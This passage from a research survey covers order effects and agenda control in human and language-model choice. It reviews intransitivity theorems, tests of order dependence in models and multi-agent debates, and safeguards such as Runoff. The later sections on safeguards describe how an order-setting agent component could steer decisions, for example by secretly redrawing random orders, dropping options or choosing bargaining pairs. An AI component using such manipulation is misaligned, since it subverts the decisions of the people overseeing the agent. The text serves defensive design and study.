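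The studies also found that choices change when the experimenter splits one cue into several or groups the cues differently. In the four-option example, with price, speed and comfort as the voting components, x beats y because only comfort favours y. If comfort is split into seating, noise and temperature, and all three rank the options as comfort did, y beats x by three votes to two. The three comfort cues now form a majority, so y beats every other option and the order no longer matters. Deciding how to list the criteria may therefore give more power over the outcome than setting the order.

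Majority rule can create cycles even when the only attribute is money. Take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. The first pays $2, $4 or $9, the second $1, $6 or $8, and the third $3, $5 or $7. With independent draws, the first lottery has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, the second has the same chance of beating the third, and so does the third of beating the first. All three pay $5 on average. *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (2020) treats such paradoxes as the individual's version of Condorcet's. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed pairs of lotteries on this principle and found evidence of cycles in people's choices, though Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that critics attribute the cycles to changing preferences and errors.

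### Order effects that need no cycle

Even people without cyclical preferences may favour an option because of its position. In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) had 142 people taste two, three, four or five glasses of wine and name their favourite at the end. The participants expected different wines made from the same grape, but each person got the same wine in every glass. With two glasses, people chose the first about 70% of the time. They also chose the first more often than the second or third in the longer sequences. With four or five glasses, the last one had an advantage as well, but mainly among people who knew more about wine.

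Mantonakis and colleagues explain both effects with a simple model. The taster compares each new wine with the current favourite, and the favourite wins 70% of the time. With four glasses, the first has to win three comparisons and is chosen 34% of the time. The second is chosen 15% of the time and the third 21%. The last is chosen 30% of the time because it has to win only one comparison. They suggest that less knowledgeable tasters are less persistent in making these comparisons, so later wines get fewer chances to replace the favourite.

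The model needs only a fixed bias towards the current favourite. But each sequence length had only 32 to 44 tasters, and the wines were identical, so tasters had no real preference that the order could override. The effect would probably be smaller with wines that clearly differ.

The order of information can matter too, even with only two options, where a cycle is impossible. In *Leader-Driven Primacy*, Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) studied choices between two brands and began with information that favoured one of them. That brand became the early leader, and people then judged later information in its favour. The first study found this effect with two equally attractive brands, and the second found it when one brand was inferior. The effect occurred even when people weren't asked which brand was ahead. The third study reduced it by encouraging people to consider the information brand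 by brand, which suggests that evaluating each option completely before comparing them is a simple safeguard.

Choosing in stages can also help someone with limited attention. Das (2026), in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, gives the example of a person who values coffee at 8, juice at 7 and tea at 6. Looking at all three at once, the person may overlook the coffee and choose juice. If they choose first between coffee and tea, and then between the winner and juice, they compare coffee with each of the others and choose it. Das has a theoretical model but no experimental data. The argument assumes that people pay full attention to each pair and that every option comes up, but a self-interested order-setter might leave some options out.

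### Choosing from a list

Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, offer a general theory of order effects. They treat the options as a list rather than a set, so a person may choose differently when the same options appear in another order. They adapt Plott's test of path independence to lists by dividing each list into an earlier and a later part.

Rubinstein and Salant prove that a person passes this test exactly when they always choose a top-ranked option and use the order only to break ties, taking either the first or the last of the tied options. They may take the first in one group of ties and the last in another. Someone who accepts the first option that is good enough, and takes the last one if none is, also passes, because they in effect sort options into just two grades, "good enough" and "not good enough".

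A bias towards the current favourite usually fails the test. Suppose three options are worth 5, 6 and 7, and a person replaces the current option only if the new one is worth at least 2 more. In the order 5, 6, 7, the person rejects 6 but accepts 7. In the order 6, 7, 5, the person keeps 6. Starting with a worse option can therefore lead to a better result. If the person splits the first list after 5 and chooses between 6 and 7 first, 6 wins. The person then compares 5 with 6 and keeps 5, instead of ending with 7.

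Rubinstein and Salant also show how an observer who can't see the order can detect that it does more than break ties. If the order varies at random and only breaks ties, removing other options can never make a person less likely to choose a given option. In the example, the person chooses the best option, worth 7, in four of the six possible orders. Without the option worth 5, which the person never chooses, they choose the best option in only one of two orders. Its chance falls from 67% to 50%, so the order must do more than break ties. Hauser's tours would fail the same test, because removing Hong Kong cuts another trip's chance from 93% to zero.

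### Why choices alone don't reveal the inner agenda

Such a test can show that a person's order matters, but not what the order is or which inner components follow it. In an early example of this problem, Hauser found that for options such as the four televisions, choosing feature by feature can give exactly the same probabilities as elimination by aspects, whichever feature comes first. A researcher who sees only the choices therefore can't tell which process the person used, although response times or the person's own description might help.

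Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, prove the much more general result that every possible pattern of choices from a finite list of options can come from some tree of decisions. At each fork in the tree, a component with its own strict ranking chooses a branch, looking ahead to the choices at later forks. If some options are unavailable, the branches that lead only to them disappear.

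For example, suppose an agent picks a from {a, b}, a from {a, c} and b from {b, c}, but picks c when all three are available. No single ranking can explain this, since c loses both of its pairwise comparisons. Yet five components can produce it:

| Component | What it chooses between | Its ranking |
|---|---|---|
| P | the results from Q and R | a, c, b |
| Q | a and b | b, a |
| R | the results from S and T | b, c, a |
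| S | a and c | c, a |
| T | a and b | a, b |

With all three options available, Q picks b, S picks c and T picks a. R prefers c to a, and P prefers c to b, so the agent ends with c. If b is unavailable, Q has to pick a, and P chooses a because it is P's first choice. If c is unavailable, S and T both pick a, so R passes a to P, which prefers it to the b from Q. If a is unavailable, R chooses b over c and Q also picks b, so P can only choose b.

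An observer who sees only the choices can therefore never rule out an inner committee that votes in sequence. Even perfectly consistent choices don't rule one out, because a tree in which every component has the same ranking produces them. *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Rehbeck, 2014) extends the theorem to agents that may choose several options at once, and *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Li and Tang, 2017) extends it to agents that choose at random.

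The theorem depends on being free to use any tree and any number of components, and to put the same option at the end of several branches. Bossert and Sprumont note that if each option may appear only once, some patterns of choice become impossible. An observer who already knows how the inner process works can learn more from a person's choices. De Clippel and Eliaz (2009), in *Reason-Based Choice*, assume that a person has exactly two inner rankings and chooses by a particular compromise. Each ranking gives an option one point for every available option below it, and the person picks the option whose lower score is highest. If the rankings are a, b, c and c, b, a, the person picks b. The person's choices then reveal both rankings, except for which self holds which ranking and the order of some options that don't affect the result.

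## Testing an agent for order dependence and limiting it

Choices alone can't reveal an agent's inner agenda, but someone who can run the agent many times can change the order and record what happens. Every run needs the same options, the same information and components with no memory of earlier runs. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the agent several times in one fixed order and count how often two runs end differently. This measures the noise.
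2. Run it several times in each of many random orders, with random pairings too if it uses a bracket. The order matters if runs in different orders disagree more often than runs in the same order.
3. Pick a target option and look for the order that makes it win most often.
4. Run that order again from scratch, and compare how often the target wins with how often it wins under random orders.

The difference in step 4 measures how much setting the order increases the target's chance of winning. In the four-option example with myopic components, w wins under 2 of the 24 orders, or 8% of the time if the order is random. The order z, y, x, w makes w win every time, so the difference is 92 percentage points. For y, which wins under 10 orders, the difference is 58 points.

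The fresh runs guard against a false alarm. Suppose an agent ignores the order and picks one of four options at random. If it runs ten times in each of the 24 orders, there is an 86% chance that the target wins at least five runs in at least one order. In fresh runs of that order, the target would win about 25% of the time.

A long list has too many orders to test them all. The tester can compare the options in pairs, then use a chain of wins to build the order most likely to produce the target. If that order doesn't produce it, the pairwise results don't accurately describe how the agent decides.

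### Telling a cycle from position bias and chance

A decision may change with the order because the majority relation contains a cycle. It may also change because a component favours whichever option its prompt lists first or last, or because its answers vary at random. Each cause leaves a different pattern:

| Cause | Repeat the same order | Swap the two options within a prompt | Change which options meet first |
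|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Same result | Same option wins | Winner changes as the pairwise results predict |
| Position bias | Same result | Other option wins | Winner depends on who gets the favoured position |
| Random variation | Result varies | No more change than on a repeat | Late entrants win more often, whichever they are |

Position bias can look like a cyclic preference. A component that always picks the first option it reads will choose x over y, y over z and z over x if the prompts list the pairs in that order. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a method that asks a judge about each pair in both orders, keeps the preference if the answers agree, and assigns one at random if they don't. This removes the bias but adds noise. If the judge's answers disagree on all three pairs among three options, the random assignments form a cycle a quarter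 of the time. Recording a tie instead of assigning a random preference would avoid these cycles.

The method in *DIAL* (2026) estimates the bias instead. It gives each judge a score for every response, plus one term for the advantage of coming first. It can't separate the bias from the judge's preferences if the judge only ever sees x before y and y before z, because a habit of picking the first option then looks exactly like the ranking x, y, z. Showing one of those pairs in the opposite order as well is enough to distinguish them. But because each response has only one score per judge, the model can't represent a genuine cycle in a judge's preferences.

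To rule out chance, the tester needs to repeat each comparison and require a clear margin. If coin tosses decided the three pairwise comparisons among three options, the results would form a cycle a quarter of the time, and taking the majority of many tosses doesn't help if the options are tied. The tester could instead run 20 independent comparisons per pair and count a cycle only if the winner of every pair takes at least 15. Three tied options would then produce a cycle about once in 56,000 tries.

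Discarding every cycle as noise is also a mistake. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) presents a method that filters out cycles on the assumption that most come from random errors, but warns that it may discard valid preferences when different options are better on different attributes. If the same cycle keeps recurring across samples, that is a sign that the method has discarded valid preferences.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) applied most of these controls to seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives, and people a self-driving car might sacrifice, with 50 items in each task. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four prompt wordings, with repeated samples and random labels.

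Chawla and colleagues tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the answers. Suppose a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. If each item has a fixed score and the noise is independent, the model must pick x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. They measured how far the answers fell short of this and compared the result with 1,000 simulated datasets in which a single ranking was true. The real shortfall was significantly larger for every model and task, even when the prompt wording and order were held fixed.

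As with Regenwetter and colleagues' test, though, a model can fail this one even if its majority choices contain no cycle. So the result rules out simple noise around one ranking but doesn't show how often the order of comparisons would change a decision. Some of the failures did involve cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

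### Order effects measured in language models

Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, tested Laya, a small model that reads a text, a question and a list of options, and gives each option a probability in a single pass. They gave it 270 support messages, each with the same 12 possible topics, and listed the topics in 24 random orders. The table shows the results for the released model and three versions that they fine-tuned:

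| Version of Laya | Average accuracy | Right in every order | Wrong in every order | Right in some orders only | Accuracy of a vote over the 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 73.8% | 54% | 14% | 31.5% | 75.2% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled options | 92.7% | 86% | 3% | 10.7% | 92.6% |
| Fine-tuned without shuffling | 92.3% | 85% | 2% | 13.0% | 93.0% |
| Fine-tuned to read options separately | 92.2% | 92% | 8% | 0% | 92.2% |

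Laya gives the same answer to a repeated request, so these changes come from the order and not from noise. Someone choosing among the 24 orders for each message could raise the released model's accuracy to about 86% or cut it to 54%.

Fine-tuning reduced order dependence by about two thirds, but little of that came from shuffling the options during training. The version trained without shuffling was nearly as stable, probably because a model that is more often confident in the right answer has fewer near-ties where the order could change its choice. Only the version that reads each option separately was fully stable, and it lost almost no accuracy.

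Voting over the 24 orders barely improved accuracy, partly because no vote can correct an answer that is wrong in every order. In a separate test, averaging the probabilities over five or ten orders changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +2.2 points, and none of the gains was clearly distinguishable from zero. A vote may still make answers more stable without making them more accurate.

The number of orders tested also matters. When Khan and colleagues compared two random orders of the 12 topics, only 12% of the released model's answers changed. A check with one shuffle would therefore miss most of the messages where someone deliberately choosing the order could change the result.

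Pairwise tests don't fully predict what a model will choose from a long list. In 22% to 38% of the cases where the models chose wrongly from the full list, the correct option had won every two-way comparison, making it in effect a Condorcet winner.

*Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) found that order dependence grows with the number of options. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, was asked to identify what a bank customer wanted. Shuffling the options changed 4.7% of its answers with two options and 17.0% with 20. The order mattered most when the model was unsure among its top few options, although the probabilities it gave in the full list looked confident even then.

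Order also matters when separate models talk to one another. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested debates between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority of their last answers became the decision. When the two sides would have answered differently on their own and one of those answers won, it was the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first, but 58.8% if it spoke last. Accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable recovered almost half of the influence it lost by speaking last.

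This differs from agenda control because the speaking order changes the information each model has. The final vote covers all the answers at once, so speaking order can affect the result even without a cycle. To isolate the effect of comparison order, a tester has to give every component the same material each time.

Early opinions can be misleading too, so the test should compare final decisions. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent debated in all six speaking orders. On three topics the order shifted the average attitudes, mostly in the opening rounds, but by the concluding remarks attitudes tended to be the same across orders.

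None of these order effects shows that a single model contains components that vote. Huang and colleagues rearranged the 17 options that Qwen3-8B ranked below its top three, leaving the top three in place with the same letters. This changed 15.3% of its answers, slightly more than the 14.0% that changed when they rearranged the top three among themselves. Sensitivity to the layout of the prompt explains this more simply than a vote among components inside the model.

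Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings, which they call a "parliament of thoughts", often predicts a model's choices better than one ranking. They explicitly claim only that models behave as if they had such rankings. Their method found just one ranking for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, even though that model failed the single-ranking test on all of them. Bossert and Sprumont proved that any pattern of choices can be reproduced by some inner committee, so a good fit is weak evidence that a model contains one. Better evidence would come from changing one suspected component and checking whether the decision changes as the majority relation predicts. In an agent made of separate model calls, the program shows which components vote.

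### Runoff

Huang and colleagues published a method called Runoff in October 2026 that makes a model's answer independent of the order in which it receives the options. It begins by asking about each option separately: is this the correct answer? Option o gets the score

f(o) = log P(yes) − log P(no),

and its share of the total is e^f(o) divided by the sum of e^f over all the options. Runoff keeps the smallest group of top options that holds at least 99% of the total and has at least three members.

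It then lists this group from the highest share to the lowest and asks the model to choose from every rotation of the list. With three options, the lists are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, so each option takes each position once. It averages the log-probabilities over the rotations to make the final choice.

The proof follows the same steps. Each separate question contains only one option, so its answer can't depend on the original order. The shares depend only on those answers, the shortlist and its ranking only on the shares, and the rotations only on the ranking. The model therefore receives the same requests whatever the original order. The proof assumes that the model always answers the same request in the same way and that no two options have equal shares. Breaking ties by the original order would make the result depend on that order again.

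Rotating the original list doesn't have this property. Three options have six orders, which form two groups of three rotations, and the original order determines which group the model gets. Here is how the methods compare on average over five sets of questions, with the share of answers that a shuffle changed in brackets:

| Model | One list | All rotations of the original list | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
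| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% (22.8%) | 66.8% (11.6%) | 65.8% (0%) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.0% (14.4%) | 73.8% (7.1%) | 72.2% (0%) |
| Jev 1.13 | 80.6% (5.3%) | 81.5% (2.2%) | 81.5% (0.9%) |
| Mercury Decide | 76.7% (9.8%) | 78.4% (5.4%) | 78.5% (1.4%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75.4% (13.2%) | 77.2% (6.6%) | 77.0% (0%) |

Jev and Mercury Decide still changed a few answers because they can return different probabilities for identical requests. Runoff does worst on reasoning questions, where the shortlist more often leaves out the correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options, Gemma 4 12B scored 57.0% with Runoff and 60.1% with rotations of the full list.

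Runoff takes less compute than rotating a long list. With 20 options and a shortlist of four, the model processes 20 + 4² = 36 options, compared with 20² = 400 for rotation. On the bank questions, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds per question with Runoff and 308 with rotation. With three to six options, Runoff was slightly slower than rotation (77 milliseconds against 67), and it is always slower than asking once.

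Huang and colleagues also used Runoff inside an agent that operates a computer by choosing what to click. With Runoff, the number of tasks the agent solved, out of 316, rose from 21 to 27 with one model and from 9 to 14 with another. They ran each version only once, so chance may explain part of the gain.

Runoff can't protect an agent from whoever writes the list of options. When an option is on the shortlist only because the shortlist needs three members, a new option with a slightly higher score can push it out.

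### What other safeguards prevent, and how they fail

Runoff suits a single model that chooses from a list. An agent with several voting components has other options:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring all options together | Any effect of the order of comparisons | Needs scores on a common scale |
| Random order | Deliberate choice of an order | Leaves the result partly to chance |
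| Averaging over orders | Dependence on one particular order | A full run for each order |
| Comparing the winner with the default last | Ending with an option that loses to the default | One more comparison |
| Capping step size | Quick moves to extreme outcomes | Slower escape from a bad default |
| Publishing the agenda in advance | Proposals that respond to earlier votes | Less room to use new information |
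| Sharing rankings | Voting without knowing what can win later | A full ranking from every component |
| Allowing reconsideration | Using a deadline to make the last proposal final | No guaranteed end |
| Giving the ordering task to a component with no stake | Steering towards the order-setter's own favourite | Orders that ignore useful knowledge |

Scoring all the options together works only if the scores don't depend on the order, and they may if one prompt lists every option. Scoring each option alone avoids this but can lose accuracy. Used alone, the first stage of Runoff averaged 63.3% on the two open models, compared with 69.0% for the full method. Components that have only rankings can't use scoring as a safeguard, and a rule that makes their decision independent of the order may give some of them special powers.

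With a random order, w still wins one time in 12, even though every voting component ranks it below z. Randomizing also fails if the order-setting component can secretly redraw, since it would need only 12 draws on average to get an order that makes w win. Randomizing the order also doesn't control which options are on the list. If the order-setting component could leave out z, w's chance of winning would rise to one in three.

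Taking a vote across a few orders may not produce a clear winner. The four rotations of z, y, x, w produce the winners w, z, y and x respectively, so a vote across them is a four-way tie. Running all 24 orders would favour y, which wins ten of them, but a longer list has far too many orders to run them all.

Comparing the winner with the default at the end stops w in the example, because the default, z, beats it 3–0. The order-setting component can then get nothing better than y. But how well this check works depends on which option is the default. If x were the default and the order-setting component could leave options out, it could propose only w, which would beat x by two votes to one, and z would never come to a vote.

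Combining safeguards closes some of these gaps. Suppose the agent fixes the full list first, compares w, x and y in a random order, and then compares the winner with z. The last of the three to enter always wins that round, but only y beats z. So the agent ends with y a third of the time and z two thirds of the time, and never with w or x.

Capping step size limits how far each vote can move the outcome outward, but an order-setting component can split a large change into many small ones, so the number of votes needs a limit too. The cap also requires a meaningful measure of distance between options, which may not exist when the agent is choosing between three suppliers.

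Publishing the agenda doesn't help components that vote myopically. They end with w under the order z, y, x, w whether or not they know what comes next. Sharing rankings doesn't help them either, although a straw vote may have helped one of Plott and Levine's groups to resist. Sharing them may even make things worse if the order-setting component can also read them. The program could send the rankings only to the voting components, but foresight still wouldn't protect them if the order-setting component had three rounds and could choose each proposal after the previous vote.

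Unlimited reconsideration limits the order-setting component to y if the voters look ahead. Myopic voters would keep going round the cycle as long as proposals kept coming, so whoever decided when to stop would choose the result. The safeguard therefore also needs a stopping rule that the order-setting component can't influence.

Even a component with no stake in the outcome needs a source for its order. Huang and colleagues point out that agents often inherit the order from a list of tools or the layout of a web page, so whoever controls that source can steer the agent. It is also hard to be sure a component has no stake. In ODSA, for instance, the orchestrator is the same model as the workers and may share their biases. A tester can check by replaying past decisions in random orders. If some kind of option wins much more often under the component's own orders than under the random ones,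 the component is favouring it, intentionally or not.

### Bargaining between random pairs

An agent could also prevent any single component from controlling which proposals are considered. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) analyses a procedure that draws two participants at random in each round and lets them negotiate a replacement for the current outcome. If they can't agree, the current outcome stays. The analysis assumes they reach the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over the current outcome.

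When the options lie along a line, the result is the median of the two participants' ideal points and the current outcome. Take the three components that want documents of 2, 3 and 10 pages, and suppose the current plan is 10 pages. Nothing changes until the draw picks the components that want 2 and 3 pages, which takes three rounds on average. They agree on 3 pages, and no pair can move the plan after that.

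With more participants, the outcome may keep moving, but after many rounds its expected total distance from everyone's ideal points is at most about 1.208 times the minimum possible. No rule that must pick some participant's ideal point can guarantee a ratio below 2. *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023) adds that the bound converges to about 1.208 exponentially fast, and that no alternative to the chosen outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Participants also have no reason to misstate their ideal points if the others are honest.

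These guarantees apply to spaces called median graphs, which include lines, trees and grids. They don't cover the triangle example, where agenda control is strongest. On a line, majority voting already has a Condorcet winner when the number of components is odd, so bargaining solves a milder problem there.

The current outcome may also influence what the participants ask for. Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, give the example of students who revise a professor's draft of the lab rules and propose only small edits because the draft looks legitimate. In their model, each participant moves a fraction λ of the way from their ideal point to the current outcome before bargaining. On a line, the new outcome is

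(1 − λ) × median(U, V, current outcome) + λ × current outcome,

where U and V are the two ideal points. If λ is 0.5, the components that want 2 and 3 pages move a 10-page plan to 6.5 pages instead of 3.

Anchoring makes the starting point matter for longer. Tu and Goel compare two runs that start from different outcomes but draw the same pairs. The expected gap between them shrinks each round to at most (1 + λ)/2 of its previous size. Without anchoring, the process needs at most 7 rounds to get within 1% of its long-run behaviour, measured as a share of the whole range. If λ is 0.8, the worst case takes between 18 and 44 rounds. Whoever writes the first draft can therefore have a lasting influence if the agent stops early.

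In the long run, however, anchoring never increases the expected total distance and can reduce it considerably. If ideal points are spread evenly along the line, anchoring with λ = 0.8 reduces the long-run total from about 14% above the minimum to less than 2% above it. With anchoring, the outcome fluctuates less because each pair moves it less.

This doesn't help every group. Suppose two thirds of the ideal points are at 0 and one third at 1. Strong anchoring then keeps the outcome close to 0.2, although 0 would give the smallest total distance. The expected total is 20% above the minimum, the same as without anchoring. Tu and Goel also assume that everyone has the same λ, which may not be true of an agent that mixes fixed formulas with language models.

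Both versions rely on a random draw. If a component could choose the pairs, it could keep the document at 10 pages by making sure every round included the component with the 10-page target.
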